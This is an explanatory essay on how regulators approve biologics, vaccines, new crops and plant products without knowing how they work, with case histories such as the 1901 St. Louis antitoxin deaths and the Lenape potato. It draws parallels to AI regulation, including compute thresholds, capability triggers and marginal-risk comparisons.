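# How Regulators Approve Biologics, Vaccines, New Crops and Natural-Product Drugs, and What Carries Over to AI Models

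## What regulators do when nobody can say how a product works

Makers of medicines, vaccines and some new crops must satisfy a government agency before they can sell them. In the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medicines, and most other countries have a counterpart. Nobody could have worked out on paper whether many of these products were safe. A biologic, for instance, is a medicine that comes from a living organism or consists of one, such as an antibody, a vaccine or a blood product. Its maker can often describe its effects on patients better than it can explain them. Regulators have approved such products for more than a century, relying on production controls, tests, trials and reports of harm after sale.

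The behaviour of a modern AI model comes from billions of numbers set by an automatic procedure, and its developers cannot deduce from those numbers what the model will do. Legislators and researchers have therefore begun to ask how much of regulators' older practice would work for AI.

### Safety by design and safety by evidence

An engineer who sizes a steel rod for a bridge can do most of the safety work by calculation. Ordinary structural steel begins to stretch permanently at about 250 newtons per square millimetre, so a rod with a cross-section of 1,000 square millimetres holds about 250,000 newtons, the weight of some 25 tonnes. If the heaviest expected load is 10 tonnes, the rod has a safety factor of 2.5. The engineer can repeat the calculation for every member of the bridge and predict, before construction starts, which part would fail first. Makers of aircraft parts also break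 specimens in the laboratory, to check such predictions. If a part snaps well below its calculated load, the engineers have the material or the calculation wrong.

No such calculation exists for an antibody drug. The maker chooses the protein's amino-acid sequence, writes it as a gene and puts the gene into cultured animal cells. The cells build the protein and attach chains of sugar to it. These chains differ from molecule to molecule and change with the feed, temperature and acidity of the tank. The sugars can affect how long the antibody lasts in the blood and how strongly it activates the immune system.

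The classic way to make a live vaccine is to grow a virus through many generations in unfamiliar cells until it no longer causes disease but still provokes immunity. The developer selects for that outcome without choosing the mutations that produce it. Sometimes the weakened virus still causes disease. Albert Sabin's live vaccine became the main polio vaccine in the United States in the 1960s, and FDA's centenary history, *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products* (2002), records that it caused some cases of polio.

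Potato breeders work in a similar way. They cross two plants, raise large numbers of seedlings with reshuffled genes and keep the best. A cross can raise the level of natural toxins in the potatoes, and breeders find out whether it has by measuring the tubers. A plant extract may contain hundreds of compounds in proportions that change with the soil, the season and the solvent, and its manufacturer may not know which compounds are responsible for its effect.

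How much of a product people engineered is a matter of degree in all these cases. Developers choose an antibody's amino-acid sequence but not its sugar pattern. A biotechnologist inserts one gene into a crop, and the plant inherits the rest. Even the bridge's design depends on measurements of the strength of steel. The cases differ in how much of the safety argument can rest on calculation. Engineers who show safety by design reason from known parts and known laws, so their conclusions extend to loads that nobody has yet applied. Safety shown by evidence depends on observations of the product and how people make it, and the argument weakens quickly outside the conditions observed. For example, a six-month trial in adults supports only a guess about safety in infants or over ten years of use.

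### What drug law requires in place of an explanation

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, use the term "approval regulation" for a regime in which a firm must test a product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. The regulator usually sets a higher bar for launch than the firm would set for itself, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would, and in the way the regulator prefers.

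American drug law requires evidence of a new drug's safety and effect. Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs*, nobody may put a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application, which must include full reports of investigations into the drug's safety. The standard for the drug's effect is "substantial evidence". OpenJurist's *Pfizer Inc v. Richardson*, a court opinion, reproduces the definition, which calls for adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, including clinical investigations, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug will do what its maker claims. The definition does not require an explanation of why the drug works.

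A gap in the evidence counts against the applicant. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), FDA can refuse a drug because there is too little information to determine whether it is safe, without showing that it harms anyone.

A gap in the explanation has a much milder consequence: the company has to disclose it on the label. According to FDA's *Clinical Pharmacology Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2016), a company must summarise the established mechanism of action or, if nobody knows how the drug achieves its effect, say so. The guidance also tells companies to leave out speculation about mechanisms they have not tested. The label for lithium, a standard treatment for bipolar disorder, states that its mechanism is unknown.

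The law on biologics follows the same pattern but also covers the factory. The U.S. Code's *Regulation of biological products* (2021) requires an applicant to demonstrate that the product is "safe, pure, and potent" and that the facility meets standards designed to keep it so. These standards are needed because a description of the product is not enough to guarantee that the next batch will be safe, pure and potent. A batch, or lot, is the quantity a maker produces in one run and releases together. Congress also requires a company that wants to sell its own version of an approved biologic to show that the two work in the same way, but only as far as anyone knows how the original works.

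Knowing how a drug works is still useful to regulators because it helps testers guess where the drug will do damage, and evidence is only as good as the list of harms that testers thought to look for. Carpenter and Ezell regard that list as one of the less noticed strengths of drug regulation. A new medicine could in theory go wrong in infinitely many ways, but in practice the number is usually manageable. For example, many drugs put a heavy load on the liver, so researchers have developed a set of measurements and statistics for liver damage.

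### The antitoxin deaths of 1901 and the first biologics law

The American version of this approach began with diphtheria antitoxin, which doctors started using in the 1890s to treat a throat infection that suffocated children and damaged their hearts. Producers injected horses with rising doses of diphtheria toxin over weeks or months, drew blood, let it clot and bottled the clear serum, which contained the antitoxin. Nobody could isolate the antitoxin or describe its chemistry, so producers measured its strength by mixing serum with a known amount of toxin, injecting the mixture into guinea pigs and seeing whether they survived. A test of what a product does in a biological system is called a potency assay, and producers still need one wherever a product's composition does not reveal its strength.

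The serum worked. St. Louis had made its own since about 1895. According to a November 1901 newspaper article reprinted in US Deadly Events' *1901 — Oct 19-Nov 7, Tetanus tainted (horse blood) diphtheria antitoxin*, the death rate among diphtheria patients was 35 per cent before then and little more than 8 per cent among those who received the city's serum.

On 30 September 1901 the city's bacteriologist, Amand Ravold, bled a horse named Jim. Two days later the horse fell ill with tetanus and the city had it killed. Someone ordered the serum from that bleeding destroyed. But the August supply had run out, and Henry Taylor, a janitor who helped with the work, released some of the September serum, believing it was safe. A physician reported two tetanus cases on 26 October, and by 7 November thirteen children had died.

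The first newspaper reports blamed serum from 24 August, when the horse was healthy, so the deaths seemed inexplicable. Ravold told a reporter that he could not say how it had happened. The city's inquiry traced the deaths to the September bleeding and found Ravold negligent for not making sure that serum had been disposed of. He normally tested his serum on guinea pigs before release, but the September serum went out without that test. Better theory would not have saved the children, because the failure was in the handling of one batch: its source, testing, records and disposal.

 

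Similar deaths had occurred in Italy before the St. Louis case. *Tetanus in Diphtheria Antitoxin* (February 1901) describes about twenty deaths after treatment with serum from an institute in Milan. Most of the fatal doses came from one batch of vials that the institute had filled from a larger flask on a single day.

The St. Louis deaths frightened people away from a treatment that saved far more children than it had killed. In Chicago, diphtheria deaths rose by a third that November as parents refused antitoxin. W. R. Inge Dalton, a physician whose speech appears in *New York Medical Jurisprudence Society* (1902), thought the distrust was more regrettable than the deaths and wanted a guarantee of purity that doctors could pass on to parents. People were also suspicious of smallpox vaccine. Junod (2002), in *Biologics Centennial*, attributes the deaths of nine children in New Jersey to contaminated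 vaccine, although investigators at the time never settled whether the tetanus that killed them came from the vaccine or entered the wound later.

The U.S. Congress (1902) responded with what is now called the Biologics Control Act. It barred anyone from selling a "virus, therapeutic serum, toxin, antitoxin, or analogous product" across state lines unless it came from an establishment with a federal licence to make that product. Each package had to show the maker's name, address and licence number, and the date after which buyers could no longer rely on the contents to work. Inspectors could enter at any reasonable hour. A violation carried a fine of up to $500, a year in prison, or both.

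The establishment held the licence, which named the products it could make. Junod dates the separate licensing of products to the Public Health Service Act of 1944. The first regulations took effect in August 1903 and, according to FDA's centenary history, required annual licences, inspections and a qualified scientist to supervise production.

The Act did not require proof that a product worked and contained almost no rules on testing, so the Public Health Service, which ran the scheme, introduced its own controls. From 1905 it issued a standard antitoxin that manufacturers could measure their own against. In 1906 it ordered them to test every lot of smallpox vaccine for microbes, with a special check for tetanus. In 1917 it asked the makers of three serums to hold each lot until a government laboratory had cleared it. Large manufacturers mostly complied, because a federal licence reassured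 customers and weakened the case for cities to make the products themselves.

### Why developers cannot read an AI model's behaviour off its weights

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is a long calculation that turns a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. The calculation contains billions of adjustable numbers, the weights. They start out random, and so do the predictions. Training software feeds in a passage, compares the prediction with the word that actually followed, and works out for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error. It then moves every weight a small step:

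new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight

The software repeats this over trillions of words. Further training with example answers, human ratings or tasks that a computer can check turns the text predictor into an assistant. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data.

Developers choose the data, the layout of the calculation and the measure of error, but nobody chooses the individual weights. A programmer can usually find the line that makes an ordinary program reject a payment. A trained model has no such line, because one weight affects many unrelated behaviours and each behaviour depends on many weights together.

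Part of the difficulty with an antibody is measuring what is in the vial. An AI developer already knows the exact value of every weight, but still has to run the model to find out how it will respond. Interpretability researchers, who study models' inner workings, can trace parts of some calculations, but they cannot yet certify from the weights alone that a model will never behave in a particular way. Developers therefore depend on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do.

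Developers therefore have to show by evidence that trained models are safe, but they lack the short list of harms that helps drug testers. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a study of FDA oversight as a template for AI regulation, points out that the FDA largely judges medical devices in narrow contexts, whereas general-purpose models have no single use and their capabilities sometimes jump unpredictably.

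### The order of the work

A regulator's tasks follow the life of a product. The regulator first decides whether a new product needs review at all, a question that has caused long arguments over crops. In the next stage, process control, the maker fixes and monitors the materials and production steps so that each batch resembles the last. Laboratories then test the product, and researchers run trials to look for benefits and harms that laboratory tests miss.

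After approval, a manufacturer may move production to a larger tank or a new site. It must then show comparability, meaning that the product is still similar enough to the old one that the change has not made it less safe or effective. Other companies also apply to sell their own versions of approved products. For biologics, these versions are called biosimilars because nobody can show that they are identical to the original.

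While a product is on sale, regulators and makers collect reports of harm and compare them with how often the same illness would occur without the product. Sometimes they have to withdraw a batch or the whole product. The U.S. Code requires the government to order the immediate recall of any batch of a biologic that presents an imminent or substantial hazard to public health. A company that disobeys faces a daily penalty, which Congress first set at up to $100,000.

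## Deciding what needs review: new crop varieties and AI thresholds

A regulator cannot ask for evidence about a product before deciding that the product needs review. New medicines nearly always do. Crops are harder to decide on, because breeders release thousands of new varieties a year and no agency could run trials on all of them. Governments have disagreed since the 1980s about which ones to review.

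Some regulators use a process-based trigger, which depends on how the developer made the plant. For example, any plant that carries a gene inserted in a laboratory might need approval, whatever the gene does. Others use a product-based trigger, which depends on what the plant is like, such as whether it has a trait that is new to the species. A process-based trigger is easy to apply because developers know which tools they used, but it can miss the hazard, since the tool does not determine whether the plant is poisonous. A product-based trigger addresses the hazard more directly, but it works only if somebody already knows enough about the plant to recognise it as unusual.

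### The European Union changes its trigger

The EU's main law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs), passed in 2001, covers organisms whose genetic material people have altered in a way that does not happen through mating or natural recombination. It exempts some older techniques with a long safety record. In one of these, breeders irradiate seeds or soak them in a chemical to cause random mutations, then keep the plants with useful ones. In gene editing, which came later, a tool cuts the DNA at a place the breeder chooses, and the cell's repair leaves a small change there.

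In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not extend to techniques that had appeared or mostly developed since the 2001 law. A breeder who made one chosen mutation therefore needed GMO approval, even if another breeder could produce the same change without approval by causing thousands of random mutations. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) acknowledges that laboratories cannot determine the origin of identical DNA sequences, so inspectors could not tell the two breeders' plants apart.

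That regulation changes the rules for plants made with two techniques. Targeted mutagenesis alters DNA at a chosen place, and cisgenesis inserts DNA that conventional breeders could have crossed in from a related plant. According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. Until then, the older GMO rules cover these plants.

A plant is in category 1, and exempt from GMO law, if an authority verifies that its genetic changes stay within set limits. In targeted mutagenesis, a substitution or insertion can involve at most 20 nucleotides (DNA letters), but a deletion can be any length. A protein-coding sequence can have at most three such changes, and the whole plant can have at most 20 per copy of its genome. A potato has four copies, so it can have up to 80 changes, and bread wheat, with six, can have up to 120. All other plants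 made with the two techniques are in category 2 and still need a risk assessment and an authorisation.

Osborne Clarke's *EU approves lighter-touch regulation of gene editing in plants* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the reform as shifting the focus from the method to the plant's final genetic make-up. But the method still matters, because regulators don't count the mutations in a conventionally bred plant, and a plant with a gene from an unrelated species stays under the old law even if the gene is harmless.

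The limits are also based on how much DNA has changed, which is a poor guide to what the change does. One altered letter can disable an enzyme, while a long deletion may have no effect. France's food safety agency, ANSES, criticised the scientific basis of the limits in 2023, when they were still in draft. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) replied in 2024 that nature and conventional breeding already produce changes of these kinds and numbers, so it was reasonable to expect the risks to be similar too.

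Under the European Parliament and Council's regulation, a plant goes into category 2 if its developer designed it to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide, however few DNA letters have changed. Their reason for the herbicide rule is that badly managed cultivation can produce resistant weeds or lead farmers to spray more, "regardless of the breeding technique". By that reasoning, a conventionally bred herbicide-tolerant plant deserves the same scrutiny, but the regulation does not cover it.

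### Canada looks at the trait, and the United States at plant pests

Canada can require a review even when no gene has been inserted into a crop. Under its rules on "plants with novel traits", a plant needs an environmental review if it has a trait that is new to the species' cultivated populations in Canada and that could affect the environment, for instance by turning the crop into a weed. Separate rules cover novel foods. In 1995 Canadian officials reviewed a canola that Pioneer Hi-Bred, a seed company, had made tolerant of imidazolinone herbicides through chemical mutation, without inserting a gene.

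The drawback is uncertainty, because developers have to judge for themselves whether a trait is novel, and novelty is a matter of degree. Breeding ordinarily produces wheat with slightly more protein than usual, but there is no natural cutoff at which an increase becomes a new trait. Under guidance that Canadian agencies issued in 2022 and 2023, a gene-edited plant without foreign DNA now generally needs no review unless the edit affects something relevant to safety, such as a toxin, an allergen or the plant's behaviour in the environment.

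American policy is officially product-based. The Coordinated Framework, a 1986 federal policy, directed agencies to regulate biotechnology products by their intended use. But Congress passed no new law for this, so the Department of Agriculture (USDA) relied on its powers over plant pests. From 1987 it reviewed an engineered plant if the developer had used DNA from a plant pest or had used a pest to deliver the new gene. Most developers had, because the usual delivery tool was a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants. A developer who used no plant-pest DNA could avoid review by shooting the gene into the cells on metal particles. In 2011 USDA agreed that these rules gave it no authority over a herbicide-tolerant lawn grass that the Scotts company had made this way.

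USDA tried to replace the plant-pest test in 2020 with the SECURE rule. The rule exempted plants with certain changes that conventional breeding could have produced, and sorted the rest by crop, trait and how the trait works. On 2 December 2024 a federal court in California struck the rule down, finding that USDA had not properly justified it. USDA went back to its earlier regulations and the plant-pest test.

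The same two plants therefore meet very different treatment:

| Rules | Herbicide-tolerant canola from chemical mutation | Potato with one short edited deletion |
|---|---|---|
| EU until July 2028 | No GMO review | Full GMO review |
| EU from 17 July 2028 | No GMO review | A check against the category 1 limits |
| Canada | Review of the new trait | Review only if the deletion creates a novel trait |
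| United States since December 2024 | No USDA biotechnology review | USDA review only if plant-pest DNA or delivery brings it in |

In January 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which advises Congress, asked for changes to the law. Its paper *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation* argues that too many American reviews are triggered by how a product was made, so familiar products face as much scrutiny as new ones. The commission wants exemptions or fast reviews for familiar products and the closest scrutiny for novel ones. It also describes how uncertainty about which agency is in charge can delay approval. Responsibility for a mosquito engineered to have only non-biting male offspring passed from USDA to FDA and then to the Environmental Protection Agency, and the mosquito still had no American approval after 15 years, while Brazil approved it in nine.

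### The Lenape potato

USDA and Pennsylvania State University released a potato called Lenape in 1967. Breeders had produced it by ordinary crossing, with a wild South American potato among its ancestors. Its tubers were high in starch and low in sugar, so they made excellent crisps that did not turn brown in the fryer.

All potatoes contain glycoalkaloids, bitter compounds that protect the plant from insects and can make people vomit. Nobody had to measure them in a new variety. By most accounts, the problem was discovered when people in Ontario felt sick after eating Lenape potatoes. In 1970, Zitnak and Johnston reported in the *American Potato Journal* that the tubers contained roughly 30 milligrams of glycoalkaloids per 100 grams. Ordinary potatoes usually have less than 10, and breeders treat 20 as the upper limit.

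The difference is large enough to matter in a single meal. A 70-kilogram adult who eats 300 grams of Lenapes takes in about 90 milligrams of glycoalkaloids, or 1.3 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. EFSA concluded in 2020 that symptoms can begin at about 1 milligram per kilogram. If the potatoes contained 8 milligrams per 100 grams, the same meal would provide about 0.3 milligrams per kilogram.

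USDA withdrew Lenape in 1970, but breeders kept using it as a parent. Atlantic, which became one of the main American crisping potatoes, descends from it.

Many countries run official tests on new varieties. In the EU, a breeder must show that a variety is distinct from existing ones, uniform, and stable from one generation to the next. Field crops must also show agronomic value, such as better yield or disease resistance. These tests mainly protect farmers who buy the seed. Some authorities now also check glycoalkaloids in potatoes, but conventionally bred varieties usually reach shops without a food-safety review. From 2028, the same will be true of category 1 plants in the EU.

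Canada's approach could have missed Lenape too. Lenape's breeders selected for frying quality and did not know they had also produced an unusual level of toxin. They would have had to measure the toxin to recognise the trait as novel, and people tend to do that only after something else has triggered a review.

The usual argument for not reviewing conventionally bred crops is that breeders have released a great many varieties and very few have poisoned anyone. That record is less reassuring for varieties that nobody has tested. In 1986, Sweden stopped sales of Magnum Bonum, a potato that people had eaten for generations, after tests found high glycoalkaloid levels.

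### Comparing a new crop with a familiar one

Crops that do need review are also hard to test, because toxicologists cannot test a whole food the way they test an additive. For an additive, they feed animals increasing doses until they see harm, and typically set the human limit at a hundredth of the highest dose that caused none. They cannot feed a rat a hundred times the human share of potatoes, and a rat that eats little else falls ill from a poor diet. Potatoes also contain natural toxins at levels regulators would never accept in an additive, so even varieties already on sale might fail such a test.

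The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, recommended comparing new foods with familiar ones instead. Its *Safety Evaluation of Foods Derived by Modern Biotechnology* (1993) introduced the term "substantial equivalence". Assessors choose a comparator, a food that people have long eaten, and look for differences between it and the new food. If the only difference is the intended change, they treat the rest of the new food as equally safe and concentrate on the change. They can conclude at most that the new food is no more dangerous than its comparator.

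EFSA turned this into a field experiment, and the EU made the main requirements binding in 2013. The applicant grows the engineered crop at eight or more sites, with at least four replicate plots at each. The same trials include the conventional counterpart (a non-engineered plant with a very similar genetic background) and at least six commercial reference varieties, with at least three at each site. Laboratories then measure dozens of nutrients and natural toxins in the harvest. The OECD lists the compounds that matter in each crop.

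Every compound goes through two statistical tests. The difference test checks whether the gap between the new crop and its counterpart is larger than chance would explain. The equivalence test checks whether the new crop falls within the range of the reference varieties, which people already eat. Assessors need both because a difference test with enough plots will detect gaps too small to matter, while one with imprecise measurements may find nothing. In the equivalence test, imprecise measurements make it harder for the applicant to pass, because they produce a wide confidence interval that is hard to fit inside the limits.

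Suppose an engineered potato averages 18 milligrams of vitamin C per 100 grams and its counterpart averages 20. The standard error of that gap, a measure of its uncertainty, is 0.8. EFSA uses a 90 per cent interval, which extends about 1.65 standard errors to either side:

(18 − 20) ± 1.65 × 0.8 = −3.3 to −0.7

The interval does not include zero, so the new potato has significantly less vitamin C than its counterpart.

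For the equivalence test, suppose the reference varieties average 21 milligrams, with a standard deviation between varieties of 2.5. Limits that take in about 95 per cent of such varieties are:

21 ± 1.96 × 2.5 = 16.1 to 25.9

EFSA's full method also allows for uncertainty in these figures. If the comparison with the references has a standard error of 0.9, the interval for the new potato is 18 ± 1.5, or 16.5 to 19.5, which is entirely within the limits. The potato has less vitamin C than its counterpart but a normal amount for a potato.

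EFSA has four categories for the result. With the same limits and the same uncertainty, they work out as follows:

| Average in the new potato | 90 per cent interval | Position against the limits of 16.1 and 25.9 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.0 | 16.5 to 19.5 | Entirely inside | Equivalent |
| 17.0 | 15.5 to 18.5 | Average inside, interval crosses the limit | Equivalence more likely than not |
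| 15.5 | 14.0 to 17.0 | Average outside, interval crosses the limit | Non-equivalence more likely than not |
| 13.5 | 12.0 to 15.0 | Entirely outside | Not equivalent |

An application can still succeed after a poor result, but assessors must work out whether the difference matters to health, given how much of the food people eat. They also expect some differences to arise by chance. If an applicant measures 60 compounds with 90 per cent intervals, about six will show a significant difference even when the two crops are identical.

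The choice of reference varieties is a more serious weakness. If the applicant picked a more diverse set, with a standard deviation of 5 instead of 2.5, the limits would widen to 11.2 and 30.8. All four potatoes in the table would then count as equivalent.

### An allergen that a nutrient table would have missed

A list of nutrients does not reveal harms that depend on what a protein does in the body. In the early 1990s Pioneer Hi-Bred wanted a soybean for animal feed with more methionine, a nutrient that soybeans are low in, so it inserted the gene for a methionine-rich protein from the Brazil nut. A compositional comparison would have shown more methionine, as the company intended.

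Some people are dangerously allergic to Brazil nuts, so Nordlee and colleagues tested the soybean on blood serum from people with the allergy. *Identification of a Brazil-Nut Allergen in Transgenic Soybeans* (1996) reports that antibodies from eight of nine people bound to the new protein. Three people also had skin-prick tests, and all three reacted to the engineered soybean but not to an ordinary one. Pioneer dropped the product before it reached the market.

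The test was possible because the gene came from a food that some people were known to be allergic to, and those people could give blood. When a protein is one that people have never eaten, there is no such group, so assessors compare its structure with those of known allergens and check how quickly digestive enzymes break it down. These checks can leave doubt about whether the protein causes allergies, as later happened with StarLink maize.

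Millstone, Brunner and Mayer (1999), in *Beyond 'substantial equivalence'*, called the concept pseudo-scientific. They complained that nobody had defined how different two foods could be and still count as equivalent. In their view, regulators were using chemical similarity as an excuse not to require biological, toxicological and immunological tests. They pointed out that the comparison for a soybean engineered to survive the herbicide glyphosate had used beans from unsprayed plants, although farmers would spray the crop.

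Kearns and Mayers, replying in *Nature* the same year, defended equivalence as a useful tool for organising a safety assessment and said it was never meant to replace one. Trewavas and Leaver objected that conventional crops went on sale without comparable tests. In 2001 an expert panel of the Royal Society of Canada distinguished two uses of the term. The panel rejected some assessors' practice of using a rough resemblance to decide that a food needed no further tests, but accepted equivalence as a standard that a food could meet after thorough testing.

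The critics had a point about the missing definition. EFSA's later method largely addresses their objection by setting numerical limits and, for herbicide-tolerant crops, requiring plots sprayed with the herbicide. The complaint about double standards is also fair, as Lenape shows, but it is at least as good a reason to test conventional varieties more as to test engineered ones less.

### Training compute as a trigger

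Lawmakers who want to review only the most powerful AI models need a trigger too, and most have chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A common rule of thumb is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens of training text

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 9 × 10^24 operations. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold just above that, at 10^25. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the transparency of advanced models, sets its at 10^26 and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run.

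These triggers are process-based because they depend on how much computation went into a model, not on what the model can do. But they had a better justification than the plant-pest test. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that a model's general performance used to rise fairly predictably with its compute and data. A regulator could roughly forecast from those inputs what sort of model would result. Large training runs are also easier to track because they need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, and only rich companies can afford them, so small firms avoid the paperwork. A developer can also calculate how much compute a model will use before training starts, when there is no product to test.

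Caputo warned in early 2025 that the link was weakening. Developers were improving their models in ways that a count of training operations does not capture, such as having them reason for longer before answering.

Anthropic provided better evidence on 4 December 2026, when its chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models had advanced the state of the art, and a law that relied on a 10^26 threshold alone would not have covered them.

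SB 53 does a little better than that, because some of its duties apply to the company as a whole. A developer that has trained one model above the threshold must publish a safety framework if its annual revenue also exceeds $500 million. Smaller developers with a model above the threshold have lighter duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents. But a developer must publish a report with a new model only if that model is itself above the threshold, so some of the most capable models of 2026 could have gone on sale without a report.

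The disclosure does not cover the largest models. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, took the disclosure as bad news for proposed treaties that depend on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" was consistent with Anthropic's biggest models being above 10^26 operations. As training becomes more efficient, increasingly capable models also fall below a fixed threshold. Nesov guessed that new methods in 2026 made each operation about three times as productive. If so, a model that once took 3 × 10^26 operations would now take 10^26, and after another such improvement a developer could build an equally capable model well below California's threshold.

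Anthropic wants to lower the training-compute threshold, as co-founder Sam McCandlish explains in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company had supported 10^26 FLOPs in SB 53 as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. He also wants regulators to look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

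David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, opposes the lower figure. In October, he warned that a draft federal bill with a 10^25 threshold would eventually cover much smaller companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) adds the argument that leading models use about 10^27 operations, roughly 100 times the threshold. Kaplan's disclosure a few days later weakened that argument, since a model trained with just under 10^26 operations is less than ten times above the threshold. The worry about small companies is harder to dismiss, because as chips get cheaper, more of these companies will pass any fixed threshold, whether or not their models are dangerous. A revenue test like California's would spare them the heaviest duties,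 but oversight would be weaker if a small firm built a dangerous model.

### Triggers that depend on capability

The AI Act's formal test is closer to Canada's approach. A model falls under its strictest rules for general-purpose models if it has "high-impact capabilities", and passing 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that it does. The European Commission can also designate a model that used less. Caputo still expects officials to rely mainly on the compute threshold, because they have limited staff and need some way to choose which models to examine.

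AI companies already use capability triggers in their own safety policies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers name in advance the capabilities that would create intolerable risk without adequate safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. Testers can check for this ability by asking novices to work through a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and comparing how often each group succeeds.

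Such a study takes months and requires volunteers, so nobody will run it on every model. This is the Lenape problem again, since a capability cannot trigger a review until someone has measured it. The practical arrangement is to choose models with a simple measurement and judge them with a more demanding one. Compute can still serve as the simple measurement if the threshold is low and officials revise it often, because a mistake at that stage leads to an extra round of tests but does not keep a product off the market.

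OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested another measurement that is easy to take, perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes it as one good candidate. Perplexity is a property of the model itself, so a developer cannot avoid review by getting the same performance from fewer operations. But Kaplan points out that it describes a model before the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A limit on perplexity could encourage developers to shift effort to that later stage. Anyone using perplexity as a trigger for review would also need to test the finished model.

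### Marginal risk and the choice of comparator

For AI, the nearest counterpart to substantial equivalence is "marginal risk", the harm that a model adds to what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) explain how to estimate it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst specifies the threat, works out how serious it is without the model and how well existing defences cope, then looks for evidence that the model makes it worse. If a chatbot explains something dangerous that library books also explain, its marginal risk may be small.

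The answer depends heavily on what a model is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues compare open models with existing technology, such as search engines, and with closed models. The EU code of practice tests whether a new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, AI models already on the market. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that relaxing them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

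Risk can build up if the comparator moves with the market. Suppose each new model may be up to 10 per cent riskier than the one before, a difference that would be hard to detect with most tests. After ten models, the risk could be 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times the original level, even though every comparison was acceptable.

International food standards guard against this for engineered crops. The Codex Alimentarius guideline of 2003 defines the conventional counterpart as a plant whose safety is established through common use as food. A footnote adds that, for the foreseeable future, foods from modern biotechnology will not serve as counterparts. Regulators therefore compare each new engineered soybean with an ordinary one, however many engineered soybeans they have already approved. NSCEB would loosen this by having American agencies extend earlier decisions to substantially similar products,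 which would save a lot of repeated work but let small differences accumulate unless someone kept track of them.

AI has no long-used baseline like the ordinary soybean. The first widely used chatbots date from late 2022, and developers replace their models within months, so no model has a record comparable to the potato's. Heavy use provides evidence about common failures, such as wrong answers and bad advice, but much less about rare catastrophes or harms that take years to appear. Even long familiarity can mislead, as it did with the Magnum Bonum potato. Experience with existing models justifies some trust in them for everyday tasks, but not enough to make them the standard for the most serious risks.

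EFSA's statistics would not correct for a poor set of comparators. Suppose six models on the market help with a certain kind of dangerous request 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 per cent of the time. Their average is 4 per cent and their standard deviation about 2.4, so limits set by EFSA's method would reach up to about 8.6 per cent. A new model measured precisely at 8 per cent would count as equivalent, although it was worse than all six. Potato breeders avoid this problem with glycoalkaloids because their ceiling is fixed at 20 milligrams per 100 grams, whatever other varieties contain.

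## Controlling the source material and the production process

Testing a vial uses it up, so patients receive only untested vials. The test results apply to those vials only if the maker produced them in the same way as the tested ones. That is why the law on biologics covers the factory as well as the product. Process control starts with the living material from which the product is made.

### Cell banks and seed lots

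Living things change as they multiply. To weaken the virus in the yellow fever vaccine of the 1930s, researchers transferred it from one culture of chicken tissue to the next about 200 times. Manufacturers continued these transfers, or passages, to produce more vaccine, and the virus kept mutating. Between 1938 and 1941, some strains turned out to give weak immunity and others had become more dangerous to the nervous system, according to *17DD and 17D-213/77 Yellow Fever Substrains Trigger a Balanced Cytokine Profile*.

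The remedy, introduced in 1942, was the seed lot. A manufacturer grows one large lot of virus, tests it thoroughly, freezes it and starts every batch of vaccine from it, so the number of passages stays fixed. *The Present and Future of Yellow Fever Vaccines* reports that Brazil's manufacturer uses seeds from passages 285 and 286.

Antibody makers do the same with cells. A developer puts the antibody gene into many animal cells, picks a single cell that produces the antibody well and grows it into a large, uniform population. The developer then divides the population among a few hundred vials and freezes them as the master cell bank. BioPhorum, an industry group, explains that developers preserve this bank by growing a second set of vials from it, the working cell bank. Each production run starts from a working vial. With 200 vials in the master bank and 200 in each working bank, a company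 can start 200 × 200 = 40,000 runs from cells that are only two growth steps away from the original population.

The international standard for these banks is *Quality of Biotechnological Products* (1998) from ICH, a body in which regulators and drug companies agree on technical rules. Companies test the banks for identity and for viruses, bacteria and fungi. They also test cells that have been growing for at least as long as a production run, because some faults appear late.

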